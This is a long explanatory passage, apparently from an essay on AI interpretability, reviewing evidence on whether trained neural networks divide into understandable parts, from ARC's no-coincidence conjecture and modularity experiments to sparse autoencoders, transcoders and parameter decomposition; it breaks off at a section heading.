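In the LessWrong comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, one reader used Wolfram's ideas to argue that most mathematical truths, such as a complicated program happening to run for a long time before it stops, have no explanation beyond the fact that someone checked them. The reply was that such facts need no explanation if there were enough chances for them to occur. Ten bits can describe 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1 per cent chance of happening, about ten will. By contrast, there are far too few circuits of reasonable size for P(C) to occur even once by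 luck.

This also explains why SHA-256 is not a counterexample. Its outputs look random, as we would expect from a function that mixes its input thoroughly, so they involve no outrageous coincidence. A network that labels new photographs correctly does involve one, because a network with random weights would almost never label them correctly.

The direct evidence is limited. In the comments, the conjecture's proponents reported that in experiments on small reversible circuits, the circuits with the property had obvious structure. They also said that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

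Even if the conjecture is true, people may not understand the explanations. ARC isn't looking for explanations that people can understand, because it doesn't think it safe to assume that the structures that matter for safety will be understandable. It hopes computers can use them, for example to estimate the risk of a rare failure. The conjecture also guarantees only that a suitable π exists, and finding it might be infeasible. When a commenter asked whether a compressed table of memorised data would count as an explanation, the reply was that an explanation would probably contain many learned facts, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". An explanation of a language model could therefore be too long for anyone to read.

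### From circuits to neural networks

Random reversible circuits are very different from trained networks. As a first step towards a version of the conjecture for networks, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, asked when a network with random weights behaves like a random function. They proved that this depends on the activation function σ, which each neuron applies to its summed input. In a very wide and deep network with suitably scaled weights, the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when σ is nonlinear and its average over a standard normal distribution is zero.

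The ordinary ReLU fails this test because its output is never negative. If two inputs start with a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the neurons' totals rises to about 0.74 after three more layers of ReLUs. With enough layers, the network's responses to the two inputs become almost identical. Subtracting 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40 from each ReLU's output makes the average zero. The correlation then falls to about 0.29 after three layers and continues towards zero.

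In the network version, the surprising property would be that no input in some large set makes every output negative. Dunbar and Aaronson think the original conjecture, if true, would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If it is false, they would take that as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that AI models contain some. Both inferences need a further argument, because a trained network is neither a random circuit nor a random network.

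Nobody had published a proof or refutation of the no-coincidence conjecture by early December 2026. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) showed that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. Sceptics can therefore also target those versions, since refuting one would mean that either the conjecture or the assumption is false.

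However, an AI system has refuted a different conjecture from ARC, a stronger version of its matching sampling principle. The principle holds that, for any computation with a random input, one can estimate the average output from the computation's structure at least as well as by running it on random samples. The stronger version held that a structural estimate can always do slightly better, with squared errors small enough to have a finite sum over all sample sizes n. Sampling doesn't meet this requirement, because its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

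Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related statement, which makes the stronger conjecture very likely false. They checked the counterexample in the proof assistant Lean. They consider the result only a small setback for the matching sampling principle, and they had already found structural estimates that beat sampling for several kinds of problem. But they had hoped to use the stronger conjecture to replace the word "mechanistic", which they can define only informally, with something a computer could test.

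### What an unexplained network shows

Finding an explanation and confirming that it predicts a network's behaviour shows that an explanation exists for that behaviour, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists. For example, a short program can produce the digits of π, but those digits pass ordinary tests of randomness, and a person who saw only the digits from the millionth place onwards might never find a pattern.

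Mathematicians are unlikely to be able to prove that a particular network has no short explanation. Gregory Chaitin showed that for any fixed, consistent set of axioms, there is some length such that nobody can use the axioms to prove that a particular string of bits needs a description longer than that. The question becomes answerable in principle if we consider only descriptions that a computer can unpack within a set time, but the obvious method requires trying exponentially many descriptions.

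Failing to find an understandable explanation of a network can be evidence that none exists, depending on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such an explanation exists. Failure should lower that probability to 44 per cent (0.4/0.9) if the search would find an existing explanation 20 per cent of the time, and to 9 per cent (0.05/0.55) if it would find one 90 per cent of the time. Researchers can estimate these success rates by testing their methods on networks whose workings they know. Jonas and Kording's microprocessor experiment was a test of this kind.

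There would therefore be strong evidence for pessimism if methods that reliably explain networks whose workings are already known failed on ordinary trained networks. The evidence would be even stronger if experts repeatedly failed to learn the concepts involved, despite good teaching and unlimited time. Gauderis and colleagues add that if a network's parts have no simpler interpretation, attempts to rewrite the network in a shorter, more understandable form should fail.

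Optimists would need accounts of whole behaviours that let a person predict what a network will do on unfamiliar inputs, or after someone changes its weights. To support the Weak Principle, those accounts would have to cover most of what matters in a capable model. A growing collection of labelled features is not enough, because a hash function's steps have accurate labels too. A few well-understood neurons show only that intelligible parts can exist, which pessimists such as Smith already accept.

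## Whether training produces separable parts

Training adjusts a network until its outputs are right, so it could produce a tangled solution even where an understandable one exists. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) gave an early reason to expect separable parts in systems that nobody designed. He called a system nearly decomposable if its modules interact only weakly.

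His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles all start at different temperatures, those within each room reach nearly the same temperature after a few hours, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at one temperature. Someone can therefore study each room over a few hours almost as if the others didn't exist, and needs only one thermometer per room to follow the temperatures over a few days.

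Simon put the rates of heat flow between cubicles in a table. If the table lists the cubicles room by room, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal and all the others are close to zero. A table of a network's weights could have the same form, and researchers could then explain each block almost separately. Simon acknowledged that very few possible tables look like this, but he thought that systems with such tables were common in nature.

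### The two watchmakers

Simon used a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, to explain why systems with separable parts should be common. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and both have to stop work when a customer telephones. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces when he puts it down. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current unit.

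Suppose there is a chance p = 0.01 of an interruption each time either of them adds a part. The average number of additions it takes to get n in a row without interruption is

((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p

For Tempus, n is 1,000, which gives about 2.3 million additions per watch. Hora needs 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 units at about 10.6 additions each, or about 1,174 in total, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long. Simon estimated 4,000 times because he counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts. Five is the average number lost when a call interrupts an attempt, but nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten parts.

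Simon concluded that most complex systems in nature consist of units within larger units because other designs would take too long to evolve. This conclusion depends on the watchmakers being interrupted. If the telephone never rang, Hora would be the slower watchmaker, because he would need 1,110 additions per watch while the other would need 1,000.

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, has no obvious counterpart to the telephone. At each step it calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, then adjusts all the weights at once. A half-trained network keeps its weights between steps, so stable subassemblies bring no special benefit.

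Another of Simon's examples is closer to gradient descent. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and a thief who tries combinations blindly needs about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs about 500. The gradient provides something like a click for every weight, whether or not the weights form groups. For some functions, however, partial progress produces little signal. A network that correctly combines 29 of 30 random bits still gets their parity right only half the time. Simon's argument may apply to such functions, since a learner would need some other sign that it had a useful intermediate result. But on many of the tasks people train networks to do, partial solutions do improve the score.

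### Changing goals and costly connections

Biologists have suggested that modularity in living things might bring an advantage of its own, such as faster adaptation, or might be a side effect of something else (*Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, 2009). Researchers have tested both ideas by simulating evolution.

In 2005, Kashtan and Alon tested whether changing goals favour modularity. One of their tasks uses an artificial retina of eight pixels, in which certain patterns on each half count as objects. The goal alternated between detecting an object on both sides and detecting one on either side. Both goals involve the same two sub-problems, so a network with a separate detector for each side can switch between them by changing only the last step. Networks that evolved under the alternating goals became modular, while those that evolved under one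 fixed goal did not and were slower to adapt to a new one. Kashtan and Alon suggested that the alternation guides a population towards networks that need only small changes to solve each goal well. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) reproduced the effect in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, using a model simple enough to solve with equations.

Changing targets alone may not be enough to produce modularity. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) simulated hosts and parasites with alternating targets and found no increase in modularity at any setting, even when only half of the relevant genes took part in the contest.

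Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the goal fixed and tested a penalty on connections. They evolved networks for 25,000 generations to detect objects on both sides of the same eight-pixel retina. In half the trials, selection depended only on accuracy. In the others it also favoured networks with shorter total wiring, although this penalty applied only a quarter of the time. They measured modularity with a score called Q, which compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network.

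With the connection cost, the typical Q was 0.42, compared with 0.18 without it. The best division of the network put the left and right inputs in separate modules in 56 per cent of trials with the cost and in none without it. The networks with the cost were also slightly more accurate. When the goal changed to detecting an object on either side, they typically adapted in 3 generations, compared with 65 for networks without the cost.

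Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks with perfect accuracy at both high and low modularity, which helps explain why selection for accuracy alone didn't produce modules. The same reasoning applies to gradient descent when the loss depends only on the network's outputs.

Penalizing connections made networks more modular even when the task, deciding whether any four pixels were on, had no separate halves. A network can therefore have well-separated clusters that don't correspond to sub-problems. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found in related simulations that the penalty also led to modules within modules, the form Simon had in mind.

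### Features and neurons

Two further pressures affect whether the features in a trained network line up with its neurons. One comes from the activation function. Suppose a layer has to pass on two features with strengths 1 and 3, but its two neurons hold their sum, 4, and their difference, −2. Without an activation function, the next layer can recover the features as (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (4 + 2)/2 = 3, so storing them as mixtures works as well as storing them separately. But if each neuron has a ReLU, the −2 becomes 0, and the same calculation gives 2 and 2. The mixture loses information that separate neurons would have kept, because a ReLU leaves positive numbers like 1 and 3 unchanged.

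Elhage and colleagues say that a layer with such an activation function has a privileged basis, meaning that the directions of its individual neurons are special. Other layers, such as the one that turns each word into a list of numbers in a language model, have no privileged basis. One can apply any reversible linear transformation to these lists and undo it in the next set of weights without changing the model's output. There is therefore no reason to expect a single number in such a list to mean anything, although other directions may.

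The other pressure is a shortage of neurons, which favours superposition. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues compress a list of features x into a smaller number of hidden values and then try to recover it:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction assigned to one feature, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, and b is a list of constants. Training minimises the squared error on each feature, weighted by that feature's importance.

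A case with two equally important features and one hidden value shows the trade-off. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and has strength 1 when present. If the network stores only one feature, the best constant guess for the other is p, which gives an average squared error of p(1 − p). If the network instead uses superposition, storing the first feature as a positive number and the second as a negative one, it recovers both exactly unless both are present, in which case they cancel and both outputs are 0. The average squared error of this design is 2p², which is lower than p(1 − p) when p is below one third. At p = 0.1, the errors are 0.02 with superposition and 0.09 without.

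In their larger toy models, Elhage and colleagues likewise found a sharp change between storing a feature in superposition and not, and found that feature directions formed regular shapes such as triangles and tetrahedra. Some models had both neurons with one meaning and neurons with several. They also showed that a network can do simple calculations on features in superposition, such as finding their absolute values. They therefore suggested that real networks roughly simulate much larger ones in which each feature has its own neuron, but thought it very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks.

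Superposition makes neurons a poor unit of explanation, but it doesn't rule out dividing a network into parts, because the features may still be separate directions, each with a meaning that doesn't depend on the others. Training settings also affect how much superposition there is. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) varied it in toy models by changing the strength of weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights a little at every step.

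### Clusters in trained weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured whether the weights of trained networks look like Simon's table. They treated each network as a set of neurons joined by connections, ignored whether a weight was positive or negative, and used a standard algorithm to divide the neurons into 12 clusters. They scored each division by its normalised cut:

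n-cut = Σ (weight leaving the cluster) / (total weight attached to the cluster's neurons)

Dividing the sum over all 12 clusters by 12 gives roughly the share of weight that crosses between clusters. Some clustering could arise by chance because a few weights are much larger than the rest. To check this, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer and measured the shuffled networks the same way.

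The table converts some of their results into shares. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. Pruning here removes 90 per cent of a network's connections, and dropout switches off random neurons during training. The L1 penalty increases the training loss in proportion to the size of each weight.

| Network | Share of weight between clusters | Same, after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 84% | 85% |
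| MNIST, pruned | 74% | 77% |
| MNIST, dropout, pruned | 70% | 77% |
| MNIST, L1 penalty, pruned | 84% | 23% |
| Memorised random labels, pruned | 73% | 76% |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 65% | 68% |
| Inception-V3, a successor of InceptionV1 | 24% | 24% |

All five MNIST networks with ordinary training were more clusterable than every one of their 50 shuffled versions, so the effect is real, but it is small. About five sixths of the weight in these networks crosses between clusters, so the clusters are very far from isolated. The share is much lower in Inception-V3, but it is also much lower in that network's shuffled versions, probably because its designers built it from parallel branches.

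The networks that memorised random labels were about as clusterable as the networks that had learned to read digits, although their task contained no general pattern. When Filan and colleagues trained networks on random data that the networks failed to memorise, no such clustering appeared. Clustering therefore seems to accompany learning of any kind, including learning that involves no concepts a person would recognise, so a network's clusters may not correspond to such concepts.

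Other results suggest the task does matter. Filan and colleagues trained networks to take two digits shown side by side and give the last digit of their sum. A network could process the two halves separately and combine the results at the end. Networks trained on this task were more clusterable, relative to shuffled networks, than those trained on pairs of identical digits, where the answer was the digit itself. But mixing two unrelated kinds of image in one dataset did not produce the extra clustering they had predicted.

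Pruned MNIST networks trained with an L1 penalty were far less clusterable than their shuffled versions. This is the opposite of the effect in Clune's experiment of a cost on connections, to which the L1 penalty seems the closest counterpart. Pruning made the simple networks more clusterable, but not the small convolutional ones. The evolution experiments therefore don't justify assuming that any pressure towards fewer or smaller weights will produce modules.

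### Separate weights for the same job

Clustering groups neurons by how strongly they connect. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules by function instead. They trained a network on a complete task and froze its weights. They then trained a mask, a list of zeros and ones that keeps or deletes each weight, so that the network could still do one chosen part of the task with as few weights as possible. They treated the weights that the mask kept as the module for that part.

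One network learned to add and multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped least in the middle layers, even though both operations used the same inputs and outputs. The two operations therefore relied to some extent on different weights.

Another network had to add two separate pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d. The sensible solution is to use one adding module for both, but Csordás and colleagues found very little sharing. They gave a simple feedforward network the pairs one after the other, so that it would not have to use one module for two sums at the same time. When they deleted every weight in the module for the first pair, accuracy on that pair fell to 20 per cent but accuracy on the second was still 94 per cent, so the network had learned addition twice.

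They suggest that reuse is difficult because the network has to deliver both pairs to the module in the same format and send each result to a different place. In an ordinary network, the weights that move information also change it. Similarly, a person can describe a running parity as one rule applied 29 times, but a trained network might contain 29 different versions of the rule, each needing its own explanation. So these networks do have separable parts, but more than the task requires.

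Training a mask is itself a search, so it might assemble a working subnetwork that the full network doesn't use in that way. Deleting the module and observing a selective loss of ability, as in the addition experiment, is better evidence than the mask alone.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that ordinary training tends more generally to produce disorder, which they call a fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several unconnected mechanisms, as with the two adders. It is entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. For example, changing the hair colour in a generated picture might also change the trees in the background. The opposite is a unified factored representation, with one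 mechanism for each concept and little interference.

Fracture makes a component-level explanation longer, but each part can still be simple. Entanglement is worse, because nobody can describe one part without describing the others.

Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture was the output of a small network that took a pixel's position and returned its colour. A user chose favourites from 15 pictures, and an evolutionary algorithm produced variations of them by changing the networks' weights and occasionally adding neurons. The process had no target, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

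Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an equivalent one with regular layers. They then trained a second network of the same design, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull by gradient descent, which it did almost perfectly. Since the only inputs are positions in the picture, they could also display each neuron's activity as a picture and compare the networks completely.

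In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in an early layer and persisted. Different neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one weight opened or closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, the neurons showed irregular patches, and symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing any single weight distorted the picture in a way that had no apparent meaning.

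Kumar and colleagues also used a standard statistical method to check whether the trained network had tidy features in directions that don't match single neurons, and they changed the weights along random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the evolved one still varied in meaningful ways. The disorder also appeared in networks that used only ReLUs.

This is clear evidence that networks with the same outputs can differ greatly inside, but weaker evidence about training in general. The training data included every pixel of a single picture, so a solution based on symmetry had no advantage over one that drew each side separately. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on a huge number of skulls might come to represent their symmetry, although it might also just become a larger patchwork.

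They think the order of learning explains much of the difference. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, so the final network inherited symmetry and built on it. The evolutionary algorithm alone doesn't seem to be responsible, because earlier researchers used it with a Picbreeder image as a fixed target and got much more bloated networks. By the same reasoning, a language model that learns arithmetic and calculus at the same time may develop a separate, makeshift version of arithmetic to use in calculus.

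The evidence from language models is mostly indirect. GPT-3, a model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. GPT-4 may have one procedure for counting, or enough separate procedures to cover both cases, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

### Later tests

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) tested which parts of the Picbreeder result depend on evolution by replacing the human users with AI models that can judge images. One of the resulting networks, which produced an image of a skull, was less fractured than the gradient-trained one, and most changes to its weights still left something like a skull. But it had no separate controls for features such as the mouth or eyes. Although this is only one example, it suggests that searching without a fixed target helps even when no person does the choosing.

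Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, asked whether gradient descent could find tidy solutions in a better-shaped network. They kept the evolved network's sparse wiring, randomised its other weights and retrained it. Many of the neurons became symmetrical. Without knowing the evolved wiring, they got a similar result by repeatedly removing neurons that closely duplicated others in the same layer. In one case this reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343.

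To score the results, they changed each remaining weight slightly and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights scored zero on all three test pictures, while removing duplicates always scored above zero. The score evidently depended more on which connections remained than on how many. It also peaked at a particular number of layers for each picture and fell quickly on either side. The measure is imperfect because a weight that does almost nothing also passes the test.

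Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training objective instead. They trained a second network alongside the main one to compress and reconstruct its activations. The main network had to do its task while keeping its activations easy to compress. When they trained it to draw a Picbreeder butterfly, its neurons followed the butterfly's shape much more closely than those of an ordinary network with nearly the same output.

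They also tried this on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic with only 97 possible answers. Small transformers often memorise the training examples of such a task long before they can solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. When weight decay was used both with and without the new method, the method's fastest version reached 99 per cent accuracy on new examples in about a twelfth of the steps. This shows that regular activations can help a network generalise, but a regular pattern is not necessarily a separate part with its own role.

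The ordinary transformer in the same experiment complicates the claim that gradient descent produces disorder. With weight decay alone, it also developed highly regular patterns, which emerged gradually while its accuracy on new examples was still near zero. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) gives another case in which ordinary training produced an orderly result. A recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time, had to estimate two hidden quantities from a series of observations. When the researchers trained all its weights, its estimates remained distinct to the end of the series. When they trained only the input and output weights, the estimates became entangled as observations accumulated.

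### Conditions that favour separable parts

Ordinary training can produce separable parts, but these experiments don't suggest that it does so reliably. Trained networks tend to use different weights for different jobs, but they often don't reuse those weights when the same job comes up again.

The conditions that helped all gave tidy solutions an advantage beyond accuracy on a fixed set of examples. In Kashtan and Alon's experiment, tidy solutions adapted better to the next goal, and in the modular arithmetic task, they worked on examples outside the training set. Large language models meet a version of both conditions, since their training text combines the same sub-problems, such as grammar and arithmetic, in many different ways. But they are trained on all these combinations mixed together from the start, which Kumar and colleagues blame for fracture. To decide between these views, researchers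 would have to follow how a shared skill develops inside a large model, and experiments on pictures and small arithmetic tasks can't substitute for that.

Developers can also encourage separate parts directly. Filan and colleagues initialised some MNIST networks with stronger weights within ten arbitrary groups of neurons and weaker weights between them, then trained and pruned the networks as usual. The share of weight between clusters was 48 per cent, compared with 74 per cent after ordinary initialisation, and accuracy did not fall. More modular solutions therefore existed for these simple networks, but ordinary training had not produced them. The method had much less effect on convolutional networks.

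## Methods for finding the parts of a trained network

Researchers have to choose how to divide a network because its weights don't mark where one part ends and the next begins, even if training has produced separable parts. For language models, the obvious divisions don't work well.

The transformers behind most language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to these lists in two steps. First, several attention heads, working in parallel, copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Then a block of neurons, usually called an MLP, processes each token's list separately.

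### Why neurons, heads and layers fail as units

Polysemantic neurons are as common in language models as in image classifiers, and larger units have similar problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single attention heads also have several unrelated roles, and that a network can spread one attention computation over several heads. Whole layers are too coarse to serve as the parts, and some representations seem to span more than one layer.

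Researchers have also used standard statistical methods, such as principal component analysis, to look for important combinations of neurons. These methods can't find more combinations than there are neurons in the data they analyse. A network that uses superposition represents more features than that, so these methods will miss some.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can find more directions than there are neurons. It is a small extra network with two parts. The encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero. The decoder gives each entry a direction and adds up the directions in the amounts listed in z, which produces a reconstruction x̂:

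z = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty that pushes entries of z towards zero, and λ sets its strength. Training must also keep every direction at length 1, or it could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the entries smaller.

Suppose, for example, that a layer holds two numbers but represents three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

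d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the second feature is present, at strength 2, the layer holds (−1, 1.73). The feature cannot be identified from either number alone. A well-trained encoder measures how far the list points along each direction, which gives −1, 2 and −1, and the cut-off turns these into 0, 2 and 0. The decoder returns 2 × d₂ = (−1, 1.73), which is exactly the original list. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is 0.2. An autoencoder that had learned the directions (−1, 0) and (0, 1) could reproduce the same list, but it would need entries of 1 and 1.73, for a loss of 0.27, so the penalty favours the direction that matches the feature.

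Features that appear together interfere with each other here, as they did in the pentagon. A real model's lists have thousands of numbers, so directions overlap much less and many features can be active at once. Many recent versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z, a rule called TopK.

Sparse autoencoders have found many recognisable features. Early work on small transformers found entries for DNA sequences and legal terms. Later work applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, with 16 million entries in the GPT-4 autoencoder. Sharkey and colleagues mention one entry that was more accurate than a standard dataset's official labels at tracking whether a sentence was grammatical.

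However, researchers looking for a particular concept often don't find a feature for it. Autoencoders trained on a model's ordinary training text generally had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat conversations did. The features found therefore depend partly on the text that researchers choose.

### How much sparse autoencoders miss

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations made from known features. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers generated from a set of 3,200 features, about 20 of which were active at a time. Some features were much rarer than others, as in real models. Four leading types of sparse autoencoder all explained 71 per cent of the variation in the activations.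 TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them the most common ones.

They also trained autoencoders on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, while restricting what parts of the autoencoders could learn. In one version, every direction had to stay close to a random starting direction. In others, the directions or the encoder weights stayed fixed at random values. These restricted autoencoders did nearly as well as normal ones on standard tests. They scored 0.87 on an automatic measure of how interpretable the features were, compared with 0.90 for normal training, and 0.73 on a test of using features to edit the model's knowledge, compared with 0.72.

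This shows that high scores on these tests are weak evidence that the entries match the network's own features. Normal autoencoders may still find something real, since a direction that has to stay "close" to its starting point can turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves training considerable freedom.

The usual measure of reconstruction can also be misleading. Some language models produce enormous activations on a few tokens, mostly regardless of the text's content, and these activations lie along one direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that this direction accounted for about 99.9 per cent of the variation in a middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B. Their autoencoder explained 99.96 per cent of the total variation but missed 33 per cent of the variation outside that direction.

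The two figures are consistent. Suppose the total variation is 890 units, of which 889 lie along the dominant direction. An autoencoder that reconstructs those 889 correctly but loses a third of the remaining unit misses less than 0.04 per cent of the total. In the models Delisle and Tan tested, 12 to 33 per cent of the variation outside the dominant direction remained unexplained. Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards cut this error by about a third in Qwen, but by less than 5 per cent in the other models.

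Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a linear formula can predict much of the autoencoders' error from the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoders systematically miss some structure. In one study, replacing GPT-2 small's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder trained on general text reduced the model's performance by 40 per cent. The reduction was 10 per cent when the autoencoder was trained on text for the task at hand.

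### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer represents but not how the network computed it. To connect a feature before an MLP block with one after it, a researcher would have to trace the effect through a very large number of neurons, each with its own activation threshold. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders as a way around this problem. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input. It approximates the block with a wider layer in which few neurons are active at once.

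The connection between two transcoder features in different layers can then be described by a single number. Suppose an earlier feature adds (1, 2) to the residual stream per unit of activation, and a later feature's encoder has the weights (3, −1). The strength of the connection is 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1. If the earlier feature has an activation of 4, it adds 4 × 1 = 4 to the later feature's total input.

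Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP block there and in every later layer. This shortens explanations because one feature, instead of many, can represent a property that several blocks pass on. They trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer language model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model.

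To see how much the features captured, they replaced all the MLP blocks of the 18-layer model with the transcoder. The replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts, so it often behaved differently from the model it was meant to explain. The test was fairly hard, because they used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.

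When they study a single prompt, they therefore add the transcoder's errors back in at each layer and keep the original attention patterns fixed. The corrected model matches the original exactly because they built it to, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. They then draw a graph of which features raised or lowered which others.

For example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each led to features for writing that word's first letter in the right place, which in turn led to a feature for writing "DAG". Other features indicated that the text was in the middle of an acronym. To check such graphs, the researchers changed the activation of one feature and saw whether the others changed as the graph predicted. They generally did, with some exceptions.

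Ameisen and colleagues prune the less important features from their graphs. With their usual settings, this reduces the number of features about tenfold and loses 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. The graphs also don't show why the model attends to one token and not another. For example, the word "National" has hardly any influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly directs attention.

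Recent transcoders still leave a substantial part of a network's computation unexplained. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tested several designs on graphs for 100 prompts. The designs scored about 0.58 to 0.62 on a measure of how much influence travels from the prompt to the answer through features alone, with no error correction. They scored about 0.89 to 0.90 on a more lenient measure that considers each step separately. The two results are compatible, because if a tenth of the influence comes from errors at every step, only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent travels through features alone over a path of five steps.

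Transcoders may do better on some other kinds of model. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 of the MLP blocks it studied in the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell] with transcoders, without correcting any errors, and the model still produced qualitatively the same images. Producing similar images is a looser standard than choosing the same next token, since two images can look alike and still differ in most pixels.

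A transcoder can also match a network's outputs while computing them differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this on a small logical network that was known to compute its answer in several steps. Because a cross-layer feature can write directly to later layers, the transcoder could replace this chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The penalty on active features encouraged this, because the shortcuts incurred a smaller penalty than the real chain. The resulting explanation matched the network's behaviour but was wrong about the intermediate steps.

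### Splitting the weights instead

A transcoder is a new network with its own weights, so it can compute things in ways the original does not. Parameter decomposition avoids this by splitting the original weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a form of this called adversarial parameter decomposition to every layer of a small language model.

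The weights between two lists of activations form a table, or matrix, W. The simplest kind of matrix has rank one, which means that it has a single reading direction v and a single writing direction u. It measures how far its input points along v and outputs that multiple of u. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of such pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that the network performs in superposition.

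Many different sets of pieces can have the same sum. For example, the matrix that returns a pair of numbers unchanged is the sum of a piece that copies the first number and a piece that copies the second. It is also the sum of a piece that keeps the part of the input along the diagonal (1, 1) and a piece that keeps the part along (1, −1). For the input (2, 0), these diagonal pieces output (1, 1) and (1, −1), which add up to (2, 0). If only one of the two numbers is nonzero at a time, the copying pieces are the better description, because each input needs only one copying piece but both diagonal pieces.

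Bushnaq and colleagues therefore look for pieces that meet four requirements:

- **Parameter-faithful:** the pieces add up to the network's weights.
- **Minimal:** as few pieces as possible matter on any particular input.
- **Mechanistically faithful:** any set of pieces that includes all the ones that matter is enough to produce the network's output.
- **Simple:** each piece does as little as possible.

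The method puts whatever the pieces fail to reproduce in W into a remainder. Training keeps this remainder small and always treats it as unnecessary. A second neural network uses the activations to assign each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token. Training penalises high values of g, so the method counts a piece as important only if removing it makes the output worse.

Rank-one pieces can still combine two unrelated functions. To discourage this, training adds a penalty for each piece of roughly f × log₂(1 + f), where f is the number of tokens on which the piece matters. This penalty grows slightly faster than f itself. A piece that matters on 1,000 tokens adds about 9,970, while two pieces that matter on 500 tokens each add about 8,970 together, so training favors separating the functions.

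### Why an adversary chooses the masks

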